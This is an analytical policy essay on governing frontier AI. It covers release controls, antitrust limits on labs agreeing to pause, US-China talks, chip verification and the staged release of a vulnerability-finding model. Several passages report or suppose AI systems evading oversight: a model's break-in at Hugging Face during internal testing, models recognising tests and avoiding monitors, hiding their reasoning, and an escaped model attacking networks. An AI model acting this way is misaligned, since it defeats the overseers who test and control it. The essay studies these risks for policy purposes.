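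Lawfare's reading is right about how much choice the labs have. A framework that is voluntary on paper can still leave a lab unable to release a model over officials' objections. After seeing Anthropic lose its two best products for 19 days, a competitor would think hard before refusing a request from the same government. OpenAI's agreement to a limited release fits this explanation, although the company may also have thought the request sensible.

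Still, calling this "licensing" overstates it. An applicant for an ordinary licence knows which activities need one and what it must show to get it. It can usually appeal against a refusal, and its competitors face the same conditions. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. One forced withdrawal and one request are also weak evidence of a system. They look more like halt orders, issued case by case under a law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

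In some ways this is worse for a lab than a licence. The lab cannot plan around conditions it does not know, and it has no assurance that officials will treat its rivals the same way, which was the main reason to want a binding rule. A restriction that ends only when officials are satisfied, for reasons outsiders cannot examine, also amounts to control rather than oversight.

Controls on release also don't address dangers that arise before release. Restricting customers' access to GPT-5.6 could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test at OpenAI. The kind of law Amodei outlined would at least have required a risk assessment before the company began using the model internally.

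### Regulatory capture and small developers

Sacks bases his charge of regulatory capture on fixed costs. He argues that a large lab with one family of models can absorb them, but that the rules could not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that other businesses build. Hill similarly argues that continuous supervision of banks is expensive and may make it harder for small firms to compete.

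The simplest reply is that Amodei's law would not apply to those small models. California's SB 53 shows how a legislature can exempt them. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A hospital that adapts an existing model to summarise medical notes falls far below both thresholds.

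However, models below the computing threshold will become more capable as algorithms improve. If better algorithms keep halving the necessary computing power every eight months, then two years later a developer could match a model just above the threshold with an eighth of the computing power. VandeHei and Allen answer Sacks that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. That concern is reasonable, but it weakens the simple reply that a threshold spares small developers. A law that exempts them will eventually miss some dangerous models, but covering them will impose the costs Sacks describes. Measuring capability directly would help, although even developers below the threshold would then have to pay for a test to prove it.

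Karpf has a different concern, that a general slowdown might suit Anthropic very well. When Amodei published his first essay on pacing, Anthropic was winning the race he wanted to slow, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, citing a market it valued at $30 trillion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares also rose after it announced the November delay. This proves little by itself, because investors may have been relieved that no security incident had caused the delay.

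The rules would hurt different companies. The speed limit would first slow whichever company trained the most capable model, which would often be Anthropic. A follower could catch up as long as its model stayed below the threshold. The fifth principle is more suspect, because a threshold that requires matching safety work favours companies with large safety teams. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff into alignment, security and safeguards. A newcomer with 30 employees could not do that, however safe its model was.

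A legislature can reduce the risk of regulatory capture without deciding whether the labs are sincere. It can use the labs' technical evidence but have someone else write the thresholds, and it can pay for small developers' tests with public money. Amodei has already given up one possible advantage, since he does not want compliance with the law to protect a company from liability for harm.

### Rules written too early

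Another objection is that nobody knows enough to write good rules. A Lawfare commentary on Amodei's writings criticises state and federal proposals that treat AI as a static, uniform technology, because their definitions may not cover the models of the next few years. Amodei describes AI as complex and impossible to understand entirely. A threshold that Congress set in 2027 might be irrelevant by 2029 and still be in force in 2035.

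Under an alternative called "radical optionality", a government would delay most detailed rules until it knew more about the danger, but would spend heavily on its ability to make good ones quickly. It would hire technical staff, protect whistleblowers, prepare legal powers for an emergency and require companies to share information.

This is attractive for licences, where a bad standard could delay useful products for years, but less convincing for halt orders. A government that keeps its options open still has to be able to use them, and if a model starts to attack outside networks, there will be no time to pass a law. Preparations should therefore include the power to stop a model. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* discusses an earlier example, in which the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed model legislation that would have given the administration emergency powers against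 imminent threats from AI.

The two approaches begin with much the same steps. Risk assessments, incident reports and embedded evaluators produce the information officials would need to set sensible thresholds. Congress could require all three immediately and let an expert body set the thresholds later, each expiring on a set date unless the body renews it. An emergency power to halt a model could also expire after, say, 60 days unless a court or Congress extended it. That would let officials act quickly without giving them permanent control.

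### Federal law and the states

A federal law could replace state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. Companies often like this because one set of rules is easier to follow than 50. In 2025, some members of Congress backed a provision to stop states from passing AI laws for ten years. Amodei objected that AI would change far faster than that and that regulators could be left with no active oversight, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* (2025). The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

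Amodei has since moved further towards letting states regulate AI. Anthropic's June 2026 framework called for "surgical" pre-emption, which would let states regulate everything except the particular safety functions that federal law covered. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" even on safety, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and would accept only the narrowest pre-emption of rules for frontier models.

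Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would instead let federal law take precedence on matters closely tied to national security, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and leave the rest to the states. The group wants the states to keep all their authority until Congress enacts and implements a strong federal framework. This condition matters more than the exact division, because if pre-emption took effect before the framework did, the labs could end up with fewer binding rules than they have now.

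There is a good argument for letting federal rules override state rules on the most dangerous capabilities, because a state agency cannot see classified evidence about weapons and two states could set contradictory thresholds. But states are acting while Congress is not. The Massachusetts provision is part of an economic development bill that the two chambers have been negotiating since 30 July. The House version lacks it, and the whole bill will lapse if the chambers do not agree by 5 January 2027. If the provision passes, it could affect developers far beyond Massachusetts, because a lab is unlikely to build a separate model for one state and would be reluctant to give up its customers there.

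The prospects for a federal rule have improved somewhat. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, according to Parekh, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has called AI regulation a top priority. Kyle Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, said in September that the companies were responsible for making AI safe. But the president can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a lab that wants a federal rule soon needs the support of either the president or many Republicans.

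### The proposal to ban superintelligence

Some people think all of these rules are too weak. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

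Häggström explains why someone might prefer this to pacing. He compares the labs to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, who knows there is a cliff but not where it is. Amodei wants the driver to slow down, while Häggström wants him to stop. Slowing down gives the driver more time to react only if he can see the edge before he reaches it. So the argument depends largely on whether tests and monitoring will give a clear warning, and the evidence that models increasingly recognise tests and avoid monitors supports Häggström.

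Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because it would give authoritarian states the chance to build powerful AI first and would delay great benefits. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. His point about authoritarian states is an objection to a ban in one country and has less force against a ban that China joined. His belief that AI can be built safely is a judgement about Anthropic's own ability, and a legislature has no reason to take it on trust.

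The bill's definitions are a more practical weakness. A ban has to describe what it forbids, but nobody has yet built an undisputed superintelligence to describe. The ban will come too late if its list of precursor traits is too short, and it will cover systems that people already use if the list is too long. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The bill's sponsors could shorten the list, but each trait they removed would make it easier for a lab to approach superintelligence legally.

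In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, as a priority for the next Congress. That is much closer to Amodei's speed limit, since both would regulate the use of AI to build better AI. They differ on whether a company may continue after 90 days. Either law would need inspectors who could see what a company's models were doing inside the company, so Congress could start setting up inspections before choosing between them.

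## Coordination with rival labs and with other countries

A law like the one Amodei outlined would hold back every frontier lab in the United States but would not bind labs in China, and Congress has not passed one. Until it does, a lab that wants its competitors to slow down needs their agreement. The labs would need the government's permission for some agreements, and only governments can negotiate with other countries.

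### A game between two labs

A simple game with made-up numbers shows why such agreements are hard to keep. Two equally strong labs each choose whether to race or to pace. The table gives the value of each outcome to one lab, and the other lab faces the same choice.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab paces** | 6 | 0 |
| **Lab races** | 10 | 2 |

If the rival paces, the lab gets 10 by racing and only 6 by pacing. If the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and nothing by pacing. Racing is the better choice either way, so both labs race and get 2 each, although they would get 6 each if both paced. A promise to pace does not solve this, because each lab still gains by breaking it.

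Now suppose a regulator fines labs that race. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. If it is above 4, racing is worth less than 6 against a pacing rival and less than zero against a racing one, so pacing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If it is only 3, each lab does best by doing the opposite of the other, so a weak rule might restrain one lab and let its rival pull ahead.

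Good inspection matters more than a high maximum fine. If inspectors catch half of the labs that race, the fine has to be above 8 to deter racing. If they catch only a tenth, it has to be above 40, which is four times what a lab gains by winning and possibly more than it could pay.

The game leaves out a good deal. Real labs release several models a year, so if a rival races on one release, a lab can respond by racing on the next. This threat sometimes sustains cooperation without a fine, but not if one burst of racing could produce a permanent lead. Labs can also choose any speed between racing and pacing, and they may misjudge how fast the others are going. A lab that feared a catastrophe enough would value racing much less.

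The numbers also leave out the effects on everyone except the labs. Two airlines are in the same game if both would earn more by keeping fares high but each is tempted to undercut the other, and passengers benefit when one does. Competition law exists largely to stop such firms from cooperating, and an agreement between labs to slow down has much the same form.

### Why an agreed pause may be illegal

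Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Agreements to restrict output usually fall into this group, along with price fixing. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that a coordinated pause might also be illegal per se, because in form it is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

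Safety could be a poor defence even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an association of engineers argued that it had to ban competitive bidding because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead concedes that judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to outsiders. But a lab's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, whom a friendly federal government cannot stop.

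The antitrust risk of a joint pause depends on how the labs arrange it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines the ways to do this. If each lab decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. A contract to pause together is much riskier. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products. If a law requires the pause, the labs do not break antitrust law by obeying it.

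The game suggests that a pause will last only if the labs commit themselves, check on each other and punish defection. Felstead points out that these same features would help prove in court that an illegal agreement existed. Leaving them out would reduce the legal risk but make the pause more likely to collapse. Amodei presumably had this problem in mind when he wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support.

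OpenAI has already made a promise that could run into this problem. Its charter, as Felstead quoted it in 2025, commits it to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's agreement.

A merger would end the race between two labs. A single owner of both labs in the game would choose pacing, because its total of 12 is higher than 10 or 4. Karnofsky's Magma considers mergers partly for this reason. But antitrust law also covers mergers that harm competition, and combining the two leading labs would give one company a great deal of power.

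### Sharing findings and limiting output

Sharing safety findings carries much less legal risk for labs than agreeing to delay a model. Suppose a lab discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide their reasoning. If it warns its rivals, they can all still release whatever they like, and customers probably get better products. But if the labs agree that nobody will release a model until everyone has fixed the fault, they have limited output.

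This distinction is harder to maintain when the warning concerns an unreleased model, because the details may reveal how good the model is or when it will come out. Felstead warns that exchanging release dates or pricing plans can weaken competition even without a formal agreement. Labs should leave such details out of their safety reports and keep the reports away from the staff who plan products.

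Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most joint testing and incident reporting. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also argues that the labs have more room for collective safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share information through an industry non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Lawfare suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention.

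Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, has testified that its members were cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, the copying of a model's abilities from its answers, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes these concerns as a central obstacle to cooperation, though it grants that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the labs apart. Much of the evidence comes from the labs and from their employees' off-the-record remarks, and a company that does not want to share has an obvious reason to cite antitrust risk. Clearer law would remove that excuse, but it might produce less cooperation than the labs' complaints imply.

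### The legal routes to an agreement

A lab can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a proposed collaboration. The department may answer that it does not currently intend to sue or that it will sue, or it may decline to state its intentions. Felstead explains that even the most favourable answer gives no immunity, because the department can change its mind and private plaintiffs and state governments can still sue. The process often takes months, according to Just Security. A letter could therefore suit a permanent arrangement, such as a common system for reporting incidents, but would be of little use to labs that had just discovered the same dangerous fault in their models.

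Official guidelines would help more labs at once. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and opened an inquiry into the subject in February 2026. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, told the agencies that collaboration in AI can be good for competition, and that the main question is whether a collaboration would hurt consumers, for example by restricting output. An agreement between labs to pause might fail that test even if the officials applying it were sympathetic.

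A law on joint research also offers some protection. It requires courts to judge research ventures by the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss for ventures that notify the government. Felstead thinks it would probably cover labs that design safety tests together. But it excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not cover a pause unless Congress amended it.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president more freedom. Section 708 lets companies make "voluntary agreements" with his approval. According to the law firm White & Case (2020), these agreements originally gave companies sweeping immunity from antitrust law, and within a year the government approved 30 of them, including some with manufacturers of tanks and artillery shells. In 1975 Congress replaced the immunity with a defence that companies must argue in court. The Justice Department calls this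 defence "limited". The department, the FTC and the Department of Energy monitor a group of nuclear-fuel companies that have such an agreement.

The government still uses this power. On 11 June 2026, President Trump declared that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The declaration made possible agreements among munitions suppliers. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential ‘collusion’ through Defense Production Act* (2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official as saying that these would let the companies "essentially collude" on supply problems.

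The president could make a similar finding about foreign theft of AI models and approve a joint plan to prevent it. A slowdown fits the act less well. The U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs* also covers the "expansion of production capacity and supply", and the munitions agreements aim to increase production, whereas the labs would be asking to produce less, or at least later. They could argue that holding back a dangerous model protects national defence, but they would need the approval of a president who has rejected a slowdown. The act also gives the government wide discretion over whom it helps, and Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) shows how this help can follow party lines.

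The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyberattacks. A lab that catches an intruder can tell its rivals which methods the intruder used and how to block them. The exemption covers threats to information systems, so it would not clearly protect a report that a model had deceived its testers, and it does not protect an agreement to delay a release.

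Even this exemption may not last, because a stopgap measure keeps the law in force only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want the law extended through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, says that a long-term renewal must include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). A lab should check that the law is still in force before relying on it.

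An agreed delay would be on much safer ground under a new statute. Two senators and two representatives, from both parties, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026. It would let companies share information and coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI in order to deal with six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation or use as a weapon by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran
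- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- certain serious risks to critical infrastructure
- a large reduction in people's ability to oversee or disable AI
- autonomous self-improvement that creates one of these dangers
- weak protection against unauthorised access, if it creates one of these dangers or one of the four countries directs the access

The companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. If someone sued them, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk. The department could ask a court to stop them.

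Just Security's article describes abuse of the bill as highly unlikely, but its writers advised the bill's sponsors and support it. The word "exclusively" is a strong safeguard, perhaps too strong. A lab nearly always has a commercial interest in slowing its rivals, so a plaintiff could argue that safety was never its only purpose. That argument might also worry lawyers who are nervous about the present law.

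*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The AI companies have since asked for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Legislation could be slow even with official support. The 2015 act came 20 months after the antitrust agencies' 2014 statement on cyber threats, and the same interval starting in December 2026 would end in August 2028.

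An exemption would allow the labs to agree but would not make them keep the agreement. A contract could bind them in some cases. In the game, a pacing lab loses 6 when its rival races. If a court made the racing lab pay for that loss, pacing would be the better choice as long as the chance of detection was above two-thirds, because the expected payment would then exceed the 4 that the lab gains by racing. Courts generally will not enforce an illegal agreement, so the labs would need the exemption first. A real court would also struggle to value a lost lead, and a lab that never signed would owe nothing. A legal duty to pace avoids both of these problems within one country.

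### Talks between governments

No American court can make a Chinese lab slow its AI development. If the two competitors are countries, only other countries can impose penalties, and a lab can contribute little except evidence and technical advice.

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans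 must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

The incident channel is probably the most useful of these steps so far, because it can work between governments that distrust each other. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese networks, American officials could quickly tell China that nobody had ordered the attack and share details that would help stop it. China would benefit without having to accept any limit on its own AI. But a government that had ordered an attack could use the same channel to falsely claim it was an accident, so American officials would need technical evidence to support their explanation, which the lab would have to supply.

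Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. VandeHei and Allen report that Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the idea on 30 November. The principle is very close to the Chinese wording from Shenzhen, which suggests that many governments could sign such a pact.

The pact would be easy to sign partly because it requires so little. A lab whose AI systems did nearly all its research could claim to comply if a manager approved the systems' plans once a week, and so could an army whose officers had ten seconds to approve each target. A state that refused to sign would face only embarrassment. To catch a state that signed and cheated, the pact would have to define control and allow inspections.

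### Export controls and the time they gain

Export controls on advanced chips work without the rival country's consent. Suppose two countries have equally good algorithms, but controls limit one to a quarter of the other's computing power. If the computing power needed to match a given model keeps halving every eight months as algorithms improve, the restricted country will match it about 16 months late.

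Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped to narrow the lead to between four and six. According to Just Security, the White House science official Michael Kratsios said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. A lead of four to six months is shorter than the extra year or two of alignment work that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

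The labs could protect some of the lead by giving new models only to trusted customers at first. This works poorly if one lab does it alone, because a Chinese company can distil a comparable model that another American lab sells openly. The labs would have to restrict their models together, which raises the antitrust problem again.

A state that refuses to negotiate can respond to export controls on chips by making its own. A buyer willing to cheat can smuggle chips in or rent computing power through a company in a third country. The controls can delay both, but the delay helps only if the leading labs use it for safety work. If they race one another instead, the world faces the same danger with different companies in the lead.

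### What inspectors could verify

A slowdown that included China would need verification, or each side would fear that the other was racing in secret. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thinks chips are a good thing to monitor. He estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would use tens of millions of advanced chips and as much power as a city of a million people, which would be hard to hide. Many steps in the chips' production also involve only one to three companies. By comparison, each type of equipment under international nuclear controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

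In the system Belfield describes, every advanced chip has a unique number in a registry, and random audits check where the chips have gone. Data centres report how much they use their chips but not what they compute. Inspectors can also send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. Inspectors also visit to check that nobody has tampered with the chips.

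These methods might well expose a huge secret training run. They are much less suited to a rule like Amodei's speed limit, which restricts what a company may do with a model it has already trained. A model designing its successor may keep the same chips just as busy as one writing software for customers. Inspectors would have to see the work itself to tell the two apart, and American or Chinese evaluators who did this in the other country's labs would look very much like spies.

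Penalties also need to be severe when verification is incomplete. If inspectors had a 30% chance of finding a secret project, the cheating state would have to lose more than 13 on discovery for the expected penalty to exceed 4. That is more than the 10 it would gain by winning.

### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield would penalise bad behaviour by restricting access to advanced chips. He describes four institutions, all modelled on existing arrangements for dangerous technology. The table shows how each would apply to a rival state that stays out or breaks the rules.

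| Institution | How it would work | If a rival state refuses | If a rival state cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Companies report large training runs and submit risk assessments, and may eventually need approval | Its labs can carry on racing | It can quietly exempt its favourite lab |
| International AI agency | The agency sets common safeguards, monitors compliance and helps members share the benefits of AI | Inspectors cannot enter | Inspectors may find the project but cannot close it |
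| Secure Chips Agreement | Only states with certified regulation may import advanced chips | It loses imports but can try to make its own chips | Members can stop future sales, but it keeps the chips it has |
| Allied partnership | The United States, its allies and companies train frontier models together at secure sites | The partners can go ahead without it | The partners lose their lead if it steals the model |

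The chip agreement is the most important of these for a reluctant state, because it gives the agency's decisions some force. But the threat of losing chips is strongest against countries that depend on imports, and China is trying hard to end its dependence. An early agreement would therefore have more influence over China than a late one.

Belfield expects his institutions to take years or even decades to build. His case for them assumes that computing power will continue to drive progress. He acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or if developers could spread a training run over many small sites. Distillation is another difficulty because it lets a developer with fewer chips borrow the results of someone else's training. The chip registry is still worth starting soon, because the United States and its allies could begin it without China and it would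 help them enforce their existing export controls.

The allied partnership is less vulnerable to a refusal than the other institutions, but it might also make the race worse. China could easily see it as an attempt to gain permanent superiority. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates a purely American national project as having a high risk of war and of losing control of AI. Including allies would probably make the project more legitimate, and Belfield's plan ends with agreements with adversaries. But those adversaries would have to trust the partners to keep that part of the plan once the partners were far ahead.

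### If a state will not stop

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has moved from technical research into policy. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional ability to halt frontier AI everywhere. They favour using it eventually, but argue that even people who doubt the danger should want the ability to stop. Preparing it would be sensible for the same reason that a factory has an emergency stop button. But it would not stop a major power that refused to build it.

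Barnett and Scher also discuss a world in which states hold one another back by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. This deterrence does not require a treaty, so it might restrain a state that refuses to sign one. But it works only if states can see one another's progress and interfere with it. Labs would have to keep out terrorists while remaining vulnerable to foreign intelligence services, so a lab that reached RAND's highest security level would weaken the deterrence. Barnett and Scher also rate the risk of war in this world as high.

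Karnofsky's last resort is to ask governments to suppress dangerous AI projects around the world, but only if Magma or the international agency believes that this is essential and that milder measures cannot achieve it. The governments could use any means necessary, including cyberattacks and a credible threat of military intervention. If even this failed and other developers were about to deploy more dangerous systems, Magma might consider deploying its own system despite a real chance that it would cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky sets a very high bar for that choice, since any developer may be biased towards thinking that the world is safer if it acts first.

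Forcible suppression does not need the rival's consent, but it is most credible against weak states. A threat against a nuclear power's data centres is either a bluff or a risk of nuclear war, which could be as catastrophic as the AI system the threat was meant to stop. If the state hides its project, the decision also depends on secret intelligence, which can be wrong, as it was when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction it did not have. Officials would have even more reason to doubt a warning from a lab, because the lab would profit if they shut down its rival.

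Karnofsky thinks whoever makes such a request should already have a strong relationship with the government, partly because officials might respond by racing. A lab that might someday need to ask should agree with officials beforehand on what evidence would justify suppression and who outside the lab would check that evidence.

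## Preparing the outside world and responding to incidents

Even if labs and governments agreed on how fast to go, a lab could still release a model that the rest of the world was not ready for. A well-aligned model might do exactly what its users ask, and some users would ask it to break into a hospital's network.

How much damage cyberattacks could do depends on how well people outside the lab can secure their systems. A hospital may run scanners whose maker stopped updating the software years ago. A power company may be able to install security fixes only during planned maintenance, and a program that thousands of businesses rely on may have one unpaid maintainer. A staged release gives these people time to prepare. The lab first offers the model to a limited group who defend important systems, and makes it generally available later.

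### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything comparable. It kept the model from the public. Anthropic's own tests had shown that the model could find hidden software flaws faster and on a larger scale than any existing tool or human team, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*.

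Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Anthropic model in an earlier version.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. Repairs to these projects lagged far behind the discovery of flaws.

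| Stage reached by 22 May | Flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| The model rated the flaw as serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| They confirmed that it was also serious | 1,094 |
| The maintainers had received a report of a serious flaw | 530 |
| They had repaired it | 75 |

The 530 reports include some that maintainers asked to see before anyone had checked them. If the unchecked flaws are serious as often as the checked ones, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Even if all 75 repairs came in the 45 days after the launch, fewer than two flaws were repaired a day, and repairing all the serious flaws at that rate would take more than six years.

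Many of the reports were recent, so the rate has probably risen since, and Anthropic may also have missed repairs that nobody announced. But some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Businesses using a public Claude model repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were fixing their own code. This suggests the main bottleneck was a shortage of volunteers' time, which money could relieve.

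These figures also imply that a restricted stage needs to last at least about two months, even for flaws that someone reports immediately. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and by convention the finder then keeps the details secret for about 45 days while users install the repair. Anthropic's restricted stage was hardly longer than two months. By 12 June, 66 days after the launch, the company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the government had ordered it withdrawn. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that the government might not have restricted Fable if important software had been secure, and quick to repair, at the start of the year.

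### What the government contributed

Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials before the launch. On launch day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of major banks to make sure they knew about the risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). A lab could hardly have arranged such a meeting so quickly. The bankers also had more reason to believe their regulators than a company that was selling a product.

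The government was less helpful in extending access. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that some federal agencies were still negotiating for the model nine days later, while Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon. The White House then rejected a plan to give about 70 more companies access. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that officials doubted whether Anthropic had enough computing power, though a company spokesperson told Axios that computing power was not a constraint.

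On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), they were based in more than 15 countries and brought in industries that the first group had largely left out, such as power, water and healthcare. These industries had waited eight weeks longer than the first partners.

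Keeping the group small lowers the risk of misuse. If each organisation has a 0.5% chance of letting an attacker use the model, the chance of at least one such failure is 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200. But every hospital left out stays exposed, and the officials who decide may have other interests. The NSA, which had access to the model, defends American networks and also breaks into foreign ones, so it may not want every flaw repaired. A lab should therefore ask officials for advice on whom to admit, but get their reasons in writing if they want a veto.

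### Weaknesses in cryptography

A software maker can fix a flaw in its own program, but a weakness in cryptography affects every system that relies on the same mathematics. Some of the weaknesses AI models found in 2026 were harmless because the models found them before the affected methods were in use. In July, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had halved the effective key strength of HAWK in 60 hours of work. HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review, but nobody was using it yet. The attack does not work on Falcon, a related method that is becoming a standard, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026).

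On 30 November, Anthropic published an attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two new US standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Two weeks earlier, it had shown the results to several outside cryptographers who belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day as the attack, finds no practical danger to the standards at present. The attack needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has, and far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations.

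The result still matters because it means larger building blocks would add much less security to the system than cryptographers had believed. Let *n* be the size of one block. If the computation needed for an attack grew like 2<sup>*n*</sup>, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise it from 2<sup>256</sup> to 2<sup>512</sup>. For the new attack, it grows roughly like *n*<sup>log *n*</sup>, which rises only from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>81</sup>. These figures show only the growth and omit enormous factors that make the real attack impractical. The group recommends adopting the new standards anyway, preferably combined with methods based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that their owners can replace one method quickly.

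The group has 21 members from universities and industry. VandeHei and Allen report that alarm over Anthropic's discovery led to its formation. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that a security engineer at Anthropic announced the group but said it was independent of the company. The group does not say on its website whether it has any formal authority. It could tell the public within hours of publication how worried to be, which few agencies could have done as credibly, but it cannot make a bank replace its software.

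Anthropic and OpenAI had also separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the two companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. A lab needs this kind of help because attackers can use the details if it publishes them, but nobody prepares if it says nothing.

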